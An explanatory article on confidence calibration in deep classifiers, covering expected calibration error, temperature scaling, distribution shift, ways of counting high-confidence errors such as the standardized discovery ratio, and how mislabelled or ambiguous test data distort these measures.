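# Using confidence and accuracy together to detect high-confidence errors and surprise in deep classifiers

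## Confidence, accuracy and calibration in a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a photograph to a species of bird or a news article to a topic. A deep classifier does this with a neural network of many layers, whose numerical weights are set by training on examples with known labels. Along with the class, the network outputs its confidence in that class, a number between 0 and 1. Given the true labels, one can identify the wrong answers that the network gave with high confidence. One can also check whether such errors are more frequent than the confidence scores imply, but only if the scores can be interpreted as probabilities, which requires the classifier to be calibrated.

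### From an input to a confidence score

The last layer of the network produces one real number for each class, the logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. A function called softmax then turns the logits into a distribution. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

p(class i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here z_i is the logit of class i, and K is the number of classes. Suppose a network that sorts animal photographs gives cat, dog and fox the logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives softmax probabilities of about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The predicted class is cat, which has the highest probability, and the confidence is that probability, 0.844.

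Softmax guarantees only that its outputs are positive and sum to 1, so 0.844 is not necessarily the probability that the animal is a cat. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that a softmax output has the form of a distribution but does not necessarily match the true probabilities of the classes.

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the labels, and it takes no account of confidence. Calibration brings the two together. A classifier is calibrated if, for every value c,

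P(correct | confidence = c) = c

If a classifier is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be right. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to weather forecasting and reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Fifteen of those forecasts gave a chance of rain between 40 and 49 percent, and it rained after eight of them, or 53 percent. Only a long run of days can show that a forecaster's probabilities are off, because a single dry day is consistent with any of these fifteen forecasts.

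Calibration is also a poor measure of how useful a classifier is. If 60 percent of the messages in a mailbox are spam, a program that calls every message spam with confidence 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but useless. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *Beyond Accuracy*, where they distinguish calibration from the ability to tell which inputs a model will get wrong.

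### The top class and the whole distribution

The definition above covers only the predicted class. A stronger definition requires that, among all inputs given the same list of probabilities, each class occur as often as its listed probability. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 scans a probability of 0.6 for "benign", 0.3 for "inflamed" and 0.1 for "malignant", and 60 turn out benign, 10 inflamed and 30 malignant. The top class is calibrated, since 60% of the scans are benign, but malignancy is three times as common as predicted. For this reason, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that calibrating only the top class may not be enough where an unlikely outcome has severe consequences.

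The stronger property is rarely practical to check because few inputs share the same list of probabilities. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) reports that verification becomes infeasible with as few as four or five classes. As a compromise, the paper favours checking the calibration of the top class separately for each predicted label. If the labels were pooled, "cat" at 0.9 could be right 85 percent of the time and "dog" at 0.9 right 95 percent of the time, and with equal numbers of each the average would look perfect. Counting confident errors depends on calibration of the top class, because confidence is the probability assigned to the predicted class. Any measure that uses the probability of another class relies on the stronger property.

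### A worked example

Take 1,000 labelled predictions that fall into three groups by confidence.

| Confidence | Predictions | Accuracy | Errors observed | Errors the confidence implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 92% | 48 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 74% | 78 | 75 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 57% | 43 | 45 |

A reliability diagram plots such a table, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. If the classifier is calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the classifier is overconfident at 0.95 and 0.75, where the points lie below the diagonal, and underconfident at 0.55, where the point lies above it. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) notes in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that one classifier can show both at different levels of confidence.

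The usual one-number summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It takes the absolute gap between accuracy and confidence in each group, weights it by the group's share of the predictions, and adds up:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.023

An ECE of 0.023 can hide a large excess of high-confidence errors, which are the ones a user has least reason to expect. In the top group, a confidence of 0.95 implies 30 errors in 600 predictions, but there were 48, which is 60 percent more. This adds only three percentage points to the gap between confidence and accuracy because the gap is measured against all 600 predictions, not against the expected number of errors. The ECE also omits the direction of the gap. If the top group had been 98 percent right, with 12 errors, the ECE would still be 0.023.

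Real confidence scores take many values, so researchers sort them into bins, often 15 of equal width, and average within each. Most of a trained network's predictions fall in the highest bins, which therefore dominate the ECE. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) also report a version whose bins hold equal numbers of predictions. Because the choice of bins affects the result, small differences in ECE between studies probably deserve little weight.

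### Why training pushes confidence above accuracy

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made overconfidence a standard worry in deep learning. Work from 2005 had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer LeNet, a 1998 design, with a 110-layer ResNet, a 2016 design, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.53 percent, compared with 4.85 percent for LeNet. A Wide ResNet in the same study had an average confidence of 87 percent and an accuracy of 72 percent, according to figures quoted in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021).

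Much of this overconfidence comes from the training objective. The usual objective is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. In the animal example, if the photograph does show a cat, the loss is −ln 0.844, or 0.17. Doubling all three logits, to 8, 4 and 2, leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.980 and lowers the loss to 0.02. When an answer is already right, training can therefore keep lowering the loss by scaling up the logits, and the loss reaches zero only when they are infinite. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) works this out in general form.

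If the animal were a dog, the same doubling would raise the loss from 2.17 to 4.02. Mistakes during training therefore discourage large logits. But a big network soon classifies almost every training example correctly, which removes this restraint. The network still makes mistakes on new data, and it now makes them with inflated logits.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, and tracked the loss separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images. After the 150th pass through the training data, the average loss on test images began to rise. Misclassified images accounted for the whole rise, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. The softmax distributions for misclassified images grew steadily more peaked.

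Stopping training earlier may forgo gains in accuracy. In one run by Guo and colleagues, the test error fell from 29 to 27 percent while the log loss was overfitting. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, split the log loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration. They show that the two reach their minima at different points in training, so stopping at the lowest total loss minimizes neither. How much network size contributes to miscalibration is still disputed. Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated but did not claim that size was the cause, and *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* argues that size is not the only cause.

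### Temperature scaling

The most common fix is temperature scaling, which leaves the trained network unchanged and adjusts only the last step. It uses labelled examples held out from training to find a single positive number T, the temperature, such that dividing every logit by T before the softmax gives the lowest log loss on those examples. Because the network makes mistakes on them, the log loss again penalizes overconfidence. The logits of every new input are then divided by the same T. With T = 2, the animal logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "cat" drops from 0.844 to 0.629. A T below 1 raises confidence instead. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in order, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change.

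Temperature scaling is simple but works well. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ResNet's expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.53 to 1.26 percent and LeNet's from 4.85 to 2.02 percent. More flexible corrections with many more parameters mostly did no better on the image data, and some did much worse.

But a single temperature moves every confidence score in the same direction. In the worked example, a temperature above 1 would bring the 0.95 group closer to its accuracy of 92 percent, but it would also lower the confidence of the 0.55 group, which is already too low. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also found that, on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling does little to rank right answers above wrong ones.

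### What newer models do

Some newer deep networks are underconfident, so the often-repeated 2017 finding that deep networks are overconfident can no longer be safely generalised. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer image models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were all underconfident on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt was right 86.2 percent of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8 percent, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. The study does not isolate the cause, which could be the architecture, the very large pretraining sets or the regularisation.

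*Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the loss function can make a network underconfident, or overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, a model that matches images to text, becomes underconfident on the classes used to tune its prompts and overconfident on new ones.

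Language models can also serve as classifiers if the prompt contains some labelled examples and the user reads off the probability of each possible label. The old pattern largely holds here. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, measured an average ECE of 12.2 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18.3 percent for Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4-mini, although the examples were chosen differently for the two figures. Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may be part of the reason. According to research reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models are generally well calibrated about the next word after pretraining, and post-training degrades this calibration. The direction of the error therefore needs to be measured for each model.

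### Calibration under distribution shift

Calibration also needs to be measured for each dataset, because it is defined over a particular population of inputs and labels, and the same network can be calibrated differently on another population. Suppose the 600 predictions at 0.95 in the worked example consist of 300 sharp photographs, 99 percent of them classified correctly, and 300 blurred ones, 85 percent of them classified correctly. Together they give the 92 percent accuracy in the table. If the unchanged network is then used only on blurred photographs and its confidence is still 0.95, 600 such predictions will contain 90 errors, compared with the 30 that the confidence implies.

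Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or calibrated on and the data it receives in use. The inputs may change while the correct labels stay the same, as with the blur. New classes may appear, or the relation between inputs and labels may change.

Lehmann and colleagues measured how shifts of the first type affect accuracy and calibration. They took 16 pretrained image networks, put a small classifier on top of each, and tested them on satellite and aerial images with artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. On clean images the average accuracy was 0.84 and the ECE was typically below 0.04. With cloud at the third of five levels of severity, accuracy fell to 0.34 and the ECE exceeded 0.2 for 15 of the 16. Confidence fell far less than accuracy, so almost every model became overconfident. The models' calibration ranking on clean images was nearly unrelated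 to their ranking under cloud. These corruptions were synthetic, but a change of drawing style can harm calibration as much. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports an ECE above 55 percent for networks trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches of the same classes.

Lehmann and colleagues found that a temperature chosen on clean data could not counteract this degradation, and it can even make calibration worse. The underconfident models that Hekler and colleagues tested became better calibrated under mild shift because their accuracy fell towards their confidence. Fitting a temperature to an underconfident model on clean images raises its confidence, which is the wrong direction once accuracy has dropped. At the two most severe levels of image corruption, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no correction.

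## What counts as a high-confidence error

A confidence threshold divides predictions into high-confidence and low-confidence ones, and comparing them with the labels divides each group into right and wrong. With a threshold of 0.9, the 1,000 predictions in the worked example fall into four groups.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (0.9 or above) | 552 | 48 | 600 |
| Unsure (below 0.9) | 279 | 121 | 400 |
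| Total | 831 | 169 | 1,000 |

The high-confidence errors are the 48 predictions that are confident and wrong. They make up 28 percent of all errors but only 8 percent of the confident predictions. If people reviewed every unsure prediction and accepted the rest, they could catch the 121 errors in the lower row but would miss these 48.

When 48 of 600 predictions made with a confidence of 0.95 are wrong, researchers disagree about how many count as high-confidence errors. Some count all 48. Others count only 18, because a confidence of 0.95 already implies 30 errors in 600 predictions.

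### Counting every error above a threshold

Older papers call high-confidence errors "unknown unknowns", after a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) applied the phrase to classifiers. A low-confidence error is a "known unknown", because the low score already indicates that the prediction may be wrong, whereas a high score gives no such indication.

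Attenberg and colleagues used the example of a classifier that screens web pages for hate speech so that companies can avoid advertising next to it. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If the classifier labels 95 percent of each kind of page correctly, a random sample needs about 20,000 pages to include one hateful page that was passed as harmless. Instead of sampling at random, they paid people to find pages that the classifier got wrong. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents, so this early scheme graded errors by confidence and needed no cut-off.

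Work on automated search for high-confidence errors introduced a confidence cut-off. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) set it at 0.65 and considered only predictions of one "critical" class, where a wrong prediction has serious consequences. In the paper's example, a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats can separate the training images by colour alone, so it labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Each such error added one point to the search's score, minus the cost of obtaining the label, whether the confidence was 0.66 or 0.99.

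Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, state the definition formally. An input x is an unknown unknown if

predicted class of x ≠ true class of x, and confidence in x > τ

where τ is the threshold. They also note that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich used the term for errors that arise from aspects of the world the designers did not model. That usage refers to a cause, whereas the formal definition covers any confident error, including one that is plain bad luck. The term has lasted: Vandenhof and Law, in *Contradict the Machine*, and Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* both use it for answers that are confident but wrong.

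A threshold of 0.65 is low. With two classes, confidence cannot fall below 0.5, and a calibrated classifier gets 35 of every 100 predictions wrong when its confidence is 0.65. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.65 in the worked example raises the count of high-confidence errors from 48 to 126, even though the predictions are the same. A count of such errors is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold and the number of predictions above it.

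### Counting only the excess

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that counting errors above a confidence threshold includes errors that users already expected from the scores. A tenth of the predictions made with 0.9 confidence should be wrong. If exactly a tenth are, finding them shows only that the confidence was accurate. In a later conference version, they point out that even a perfectly calibrated model produces unknown unknowns under the threshold definition. They propose looking instead for errors that occur more often than the confidence scores imply.

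The number of excess errors is the number observed minus the number predicted, here 48 − 30 = 18. We can't identify which 18 of the 48 errors are the excess, because any single wrong answer at 0.95 confidence is consistent with calibration. Excess errors can therefore be counted only over a set of predictions, whereas the threshold definition classifies each prediction individually.

To compare sets, Maurer and Bennette introduced the standardized discovery ratio, or SDR. They adapted it from the standardized mortality ratio, which divides the deaths in a group of patients by the number expected from the patients' initial risks. For a set of labelled predictions with confidence scores c₁, …, cₙ,

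SDR = number of errors / [(1 − c₁) + … + (1 − cₙ)]

Each prediction adds its probability of error, 1 − c, to the denominator. The 600 predictions at 0.95 add 0.05 each, or 30 in all, so the SDR is 48/30 = 1.6. An SDR of 1 means that errors occurred at the predicted rate.

| Predictions included | Errors observed | Errors predicted | Excess errors | SDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.9 or above | 48 | 30 | 18 | 1.60 |
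| Confidence 0.65 or above | 126 | 105 | 21 | 1.20 |
| All | 169 | 150 | 19 | 1.13 |

At very high confidence, a single error can greatly inflate the SDR because the predicted number of errors in the denominator is small. For 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.999, the predicted number of errors is 0.1, so one wrong answer or one mistaken label gives an SDR of 10. The maximum SDR, reached when every prediction is wrong, also depends on confidence. It is 20 at a confidence of 0.95 but only about 2.9 at 0.65. For both reasons, the SDR should be reported with the observed and predicted error counts.

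### What an SDR above 1 establishes

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, give a theorem linking the SDR to overconfidence. If the expected SDR of a sufficiently large random sample is above 1, then the classifier's accuracy is lower than its confidence at some confidence level. To prove this, they assume the opposite, that accuracy is at least as high as confidence at every level. The expected number of errors is then no larger than the expected sum of the 1 − c terms, and they conclude that the expected SDR is at most 1.

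The conclusion is correct, but the proof has a gap. Both the numerator and the denominator of the SDR vary from sample to sample, and the proof replaces the mean of the ratio with the ratio of the means. The two can lie on opposite sides of 1. Suppose two samples are equally likely and each has 2 errors, but the scores predict 1 error in the first and 4 in the second. The SDRs are 2 and 0.5, so their mean is 1.25. The mean number of errors is 2 and the mean prediction is 2.5, so the ratio of the means is 0.8.

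Conditioning on the confidence scores closes the gap. Write a(c) for the accuracy of predictions made with confidence c.

1. Hold the scores c₁, …, cₙ of the sampled predictions fixed. The denominator of the SDR is now a constant, and it is positive unless every score is exactly 1.
2. Because the sample is random, prediction i is wrong with probability 1 − a(cᵢ), whatever the other scores are. The expected SDR for these scores is therefore

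   [(1 − a(c₁)) + … + (1 − a(cₙ))] / [(1 − c₁) + … + (1 − cₙ)]

3. If a(c) ≥ c at every level, no term in the numerator exceeds the matching term in the denominator. The ratio is at most 1 for every possible list of scores.
4. The overall expected SDR is the average of these values over all lists, so it is also at most 1. An expected SDR above 1 therefore requires a(c) < c at some level.

This version holds for samples of any size. It also shows that a calibrated classifier has an expected SDR of exactly 1.

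The converse of the theorem is false, because underconfidence at one level can offset overconfidence at another. If the group at 0.55 in the worked example had made 24 errors instead of 43, the total would match the predicted 150 and the SDR would be 1, but the group at 0.95 would be just as overconfident. The theorem also applies only to the expected SDR, so the SDR of a single sample can exceed 1 by chance, and ruling out chance requires a significance test.

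Bennette and colleagues applied temperature scaling to each image classifier using validation data, then repeatedly drew random samples of 50 test predictions with confidence above 0.65. The average SDR was close to 1 for a classifier of cats and dogs and nearly 2 for one that sorted faces into male and female. The face classifier had learned from colour photographs but was tested on grey ones. Its accuracy was 98 percent on the validation data and 81 percent on the test data, so the distribution shift had undone the calibration.

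The theorem still applies if the sample includes only predictions above a confidence threshold, because selecting by confidence leaves a(c) unchanged. It may not apply if the sample is selected by anything else. Suppose again that half of the 600 predictions at 0.95 are for sharp photographs and half are for blurred ones, but now with 3 errors on the sharp photographs and 27 on the blurred ones, so that the group as a whole is calibrated. Labelling only the blurred photographs gives an SDR of 27/15 = 1.8.

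Something similar probably happened with the cats and dogs. The reliability diagram showed very little overconfidence, but a search method that selected images whose predicted class was unusually easy to change reached an SDR of 4 after 20 labels. Bennette and colleagues acknowledge that a search almost certainly violates the assumption of random sampling, but they still take an SDR above 1 as a sign of overconfidence. Such an SDR is better evidence that confidence is too high on some group of inputs, because the classifier's scores may still be right on average at every confidence level.

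### When to use each count

The threshold count is the right measure when every confident error does harm. Suppose a company accepts a million answers a month at confidence 0.95 without review. If the classifier is calibrated, the SDR is about 1, but the company still acts on 50,000 wrong answers a month.

Log monitoring is one such case. In *Too Sure to Be Safe*, Li, Wang and Lu (2026) studied classifiers that label sequences of supercomputer log messages as normal or anomalous. A false alarm wastes an operator's time, but the operator still looks at the case. If the classifier labels an anomaly "normal" with high confidence, the monitoring system may suppress further checks. The missed anomaly does the same harm whether or not the confidence scores implied that some such misses would occur.

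The excess count is the right one for judging whether the scores are too high. Maurer and Bennette argue that a rational user can plan for one failure in ten at a confidence of 0.9, for example by setting money aside or arranging a second check, but cannot plan for failures beyond that rate. An excess is therefore a reason to recalibrate the classifier or stop relying on its scores, whereas a large threshold count may only reflect a large number of predictions.

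Changing the confidence scores can improve either count without correcting any answers. If the confidence of the 600 predictions fell from 0.95 to 0.92, the expected number of errors would rise to 48 and the excess would disappear. At 0.89, with a threshold of 0.9, the group would have no high-confidence errors, but its 552 correct answers would no longer count as high-confidence either.

### What averages hide

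Li and colleagues measured confidence on error, the average confidence of the wrong predictions. It is about 0.76 in the worked example. In one experiment, as they enlarged a simple neural network step by step, confidence on error rose from 0.90 to nearly 0.99, while accuracy stayed above 0.999 and the expected calibration error (ECE) stayed extremely small. The ECE depended almost entirely on the correct predictions because fewer than one in 1,000 predictions was wrong.

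Confidence on error and ECE can move in opposite directions. When Li and colleagues increased the number of log messages in each input from 5 to 30, confidence on error fell from 0.98 to 0.90, but ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.17. Temperature scaling does not necessarily lower confidence on error either. On logs from the Thunderbird supercomputer, it raised one detector's confidence on error from 0.656 to 0.973.

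Li and colleagues interpret a high confidence on error as systematic overconfidence, but a calibrated classifier can have one too. A classifier that makes 100,000 predictions at 0.999 and gets 100 wrong is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence on error is 0.999. The measure also ignores how many errors there are. For the 600 predictions at 0.95, it would be 0.95 whether 30 of them were wrong or 300. It describes how severe the errors are under the threshold definition, but cannot show whether there are more of them than the classifier's confidence implies.

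A similar caution applies to their comparison of the two classes. For three of the detectors, the ECE was more than ten times as high on anomalous logs as on normal ones, and missed anomalies often had a confidence above 0.9. But grouping logs by their true label can produce such a gap even when the classifier is calibrated. If it labels 1,000 logs "normal" at 0.99 confidence and 10 are anomalous, it is perfectly calibrated on the full set, yet those 10 logs alone have a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of zero. The comparison still shows that the confident errors occur in the class where they do the most harm.

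Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, recover the direction of miscalibration, which the ECE leaves out. They prove that, with two classes, the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy splits exactly into two parts:

overconfidence = average of max(c − a(c), 0)

underconfidence = average of max(a(c) − c, 0)

With more classes, the same split into overconfidence and underconfidence applies to the top class. In the worked example, the groups at 0.95 and 0.75 contribute 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.021 of overconfidence, and the group at 0.55 contributes 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 of underconfidence. Their sum is the ECE, 0.023. Their difference, 0.019, is the excess of 19 errors divided by 1,000 predictions. Neither number alone gives the size of each part. If the group at 0.95 had been right 98 percent of the time, the ECE would be the same, but overconfidence would be 0.003 and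 underconfidence 0.020.

With real data, a(c) has to be estimated. Berta and colleagues fit a recalibration function on part of the labelled data and apply it to the rest. To estimate overconfidence, they only need the function to identify the held-out predictions whose confidence is too high. The estimate is the number of excess errors among those predictions divided by the total number of held-out predictions. A function that identifies the wrong predictions lowers the estimate on average, so the method tends to understate overconfidence.

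In a simulation with equal amounts of over- and underconfidence, the method split the error evenly between the two and slightly underestimated the total. On 176 two-class tasks built from the predictions of real classifiers, the median estimate of the total was 84 percent of the true calibration error.

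## When the label, not the model, is wrong

Both ways of counting high-confidence errors compare predictions with labels, and labels can be wrong. If a photograph of a fox is labeled "dog", a classifier that answers "fox" with confidence 0.99 is right, but its answer is counted as a high-confidence error. Such cases matter most for very accurate classifiers, because they make few errors of their own.

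### How label mistakes outnumber rare errors

Suppose a calibrated classifier makes 10,000 predictions at confidence 0.999, so that 0.1 percent of them, or 10, are truly wrong. Suppose also that 0.5 percent of the labels, or 50, are wrong, and that label mistakes are independent of the classifier's errors. In other words, a label is no more likely to be wrong where the classifier is wrong than where it is right. The disagreements then come from two sources:

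- right predictions with wrong labels: 9,990 × 0.005 ≈ 50
- wrong predictions with right labels: 10 × 0.995 ≈ 10

Comparing the predictions with the labels gives about 60 apparent errors, but in about 50 of them the prediction is right and the label is wrong. The expected number of errors, based on the confidence scores, is 10, so the standardized discovery ratio (SDR) is about 6, even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

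The same rate of label mistakes hardly matters at lower confidence. In the earlier worked example, the 600 predictions at 0.95 confidence should have included about 30 errors, but 48 disagreed with their labels. Label mistakes at this rate would account for only about 3 of the 18 extra errors. They could explain the whole excess only if a little over 3 percent of the labels were wrong. The labels need checking once their error rate is no longer small compared with 1 − c, the error rate implied by confidence c.

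### Wrong labels in standard test sets

A label error rate of 0.5 percent is realistic. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller searched ten widely used image, text and audio datasets for label errors in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). They used a model's predicted probabilities to flag items whose given label looked much less likely than some other class. Five crowd workers then examined each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they examined only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it.

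On average, 51 percent of the flagged labels failed this check. An estimated 3.3 percent or more of all labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15 percent in MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10 percent in QuickDraw (sketches). In CIFAR-10, 54 of the 10,000 test labels failed, close to the 50 in the example above.

These figures are minimums because the workers saw only flagged items. When experts also looked at unflagged ImageNet images, they found a label problem in 16 percent of them, and Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate for ImageNet from 6 percent to nearly 20 percent. However, more than half of the unflagged images with problems showed both the labelled object and something from another class, so the original label was incomplete but not false.

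Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, distinguished false labels from incomplete ones. Their seven trained annotators reviewed all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and drew boxes around the objects that stand out at first sight. About 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, and a third of the images had several valid labels.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Haolin Guo (2026) used these new annotations to examine the 1,892 images misclassified by all 66 classifiers in a group trained on ImageNet labels. Among those with a clear verdict, 61 percent had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 percent of all images. Another 26 percent had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11 percent were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. Guo selected images by unanimous failure rather than by confidence, so the 61 percent figure does not apply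 directly to the confident errors of one classifier.

### Experts judge confident disagreements

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' predictions with dataset labels and sorted the disagreements by confidence. The study used 160 examples from each of four datasets labelled for whether one text is factually consistent with another. The researchers averaged the class probabilities from four models, each run with four prompts, to get one prediction and one confidence score per example. The prediction contradicted the original label for 18 to 39 percent of examples, depending on the dataset. Two of the researchers then re-labelled all of these examples in shuffled order, without seeing the original label or the models' answer, and discussed the cases where they disagreed.

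When the models disagreed with the original labels, the experts agreed with the models more often as the models' confidence rose. Above 95 percent confidence, the original label was wrong in more than two-thirds of these disagreements. Across all 160 examples per dataset, between 6 and 21 percent of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. Correcting them raised GPT-4's measured accuracy from 0.73 to 0.83.

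The design favours the models, though, because the experts re-labelled only examples where the combined prediction disagreed with the label. A correction could turn an error into a right answer but never the reverse. Even in the most confident group, up to a third of the disagreements were real mistakes by the models.

Disagreements between classifier and label had a similar mix of causes in medical images. In *Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning of Pathology Foundation Models with Head-Diverse Ensembling* (Gitau, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), hematologists reviewed all 1,789 images of white blood cells on which a classifier contradicted the label. They blamed the label in 54.5 percent of cases and the classifier in 34.9 percent. In the remaining 10.6 percent, they considered both answers defensible.

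### When annotators split

Re-labelling cannot settle cases in which both answers are defensible. When the input itself does not determine the answer, the uncertainty is called aleatoric. The usual practice is to keep only the majority label, so a label chosen by 70% of annotators looks as certain as one they all agreed on.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that calibrating to majority votes leaves a classifier overconfident on such items. They use a different definition of calibration:

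P(a randomly chosen annotator gives the predicted class | confidence = c) = c

If 70 percent of annotators call a blurred image a cat and 30 percent call it a dog, the right confidence in "cat" is 0.70. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to "cat", with the rest going to "dog". Measured against the annotators' answers, the average log loss is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7. Measured against the majority label, the loss is −ln p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1. Temperature scaling picks the temperature with the lowest loss, so with majority labels the ambiguous items pull the temperature down and the confidence up. If the classifier's confidence on those items already exceeds the annotators' share, the chosen temperature is too low.

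The usual check measures calibration against majority labels, so it does not reveal poor calibration to the annotators' answers. Tao and colleagues built an artificial dataset with two clear clusters and one whose labels split 70 to 30. Temperature scaling on majority labels cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 3.25 to 1.11 percent when measured against those labels, but raised it from 6.26 to 9.64 percent when measured against the annotators' answers.

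The effect also appears with real annotators. CIFAR-10H contains about 51 people's answers for each CIFAR-10 test image. Temperature scaling fitted to the majority labels gave a ResNet-50 a temperature of 2.03 and an ECE of 4.29 percent against the annotators' answers. Fitting to the full distribution of answers instead raised the temperature to 3.18 and lowered the ECE to 1.51 percent. On ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged how one sentence relates to another, the same change lowered one language model's ECE from 10.55 to 3.22 percent. More flexible corrections fitted to majority labels did no better than temperature scaling, which suggests that the problem was the labels rather than the method.

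The temperature can be fitted with one answer per item instead of dozens. On CIFAR-10H, using one randomly chosen answer for each image gave an ECE of about 1.5 percent. This works because the loss against a random answer equals, on average, the loss against the full distribution of answers. When several answers per item are available, fitting to one chosen at random can therefore work better than fitting to the majority vote.

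The choice of target label changes the number of errors. For example, if about 70% of annotators label each of 100 images "cat" and a classifier calls them all "cat" at 0.99 confidence, it makes no errors against the majority labels. Against the label of one random annotator per image, it makes about 30 errors, although its confidence implies only one.

A change in the majority label may simply correct a mistake. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separate the effect of such corrections from the benefit of recording how people's answers split. They collected about six answers per image for MNIST digits and for a set of artificially ambiguous digits. The most common answer differed from the original label for about 3 percent of the MNIST images and about 33 percent of the ambiguous ones. They trained networks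 on the original labels, the new majority labels and the full distributions of answers. Training on the distributions improved accuracy somewhat, but its main benefit was better calibration on difficult images.

The ECE covers only the top class, so Pavlovic and colleagues measure calibration with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the annotators' distribution.

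### When agreement proves little

An audit that starts from disagreements misses every wrong label that the classifier reproduces. There is a real risk of the classifier reproducing wrong labels when the training and test labels come from the same process, and doing so breaks the independence assumption. Suppose the classifier in the opening example repeats 25 of the 50 wrong labels and still makes 10 errors on correctly labelled items. The 35 apparent errors are then those 10 and the 25 wrong labels it does not repeat. The 35 real errors are the same 10 and the 25 wrong labels it does repeat. The totals match, but only 10 items are in both groups.

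Gitau and colleagues checked for mistakes shared by the classifier and the label. Their hematologists reviewed 1,954 training images on which the two agreed and found 8.0 percent mislabelled and another 6.4 percent ambiguous. The team sampled by class, so 8.0 percent is not an estimate for the whole dataset, but it shows that a label can be wrong even when the classifier agrees with it.

Larger networks may be more prone to reproducing wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 networks on the ImageNet images whose labels they could correct. NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original, wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Part of this reversal probably arises because they used a ResNet-50 to flag the images and propose corrections, which favours networks that make similar errors.

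Several models that unanimously contradict a label may share one mistake, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the label is wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. When two of them both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 26 to 27 percent when their answers were randomly re-paired.

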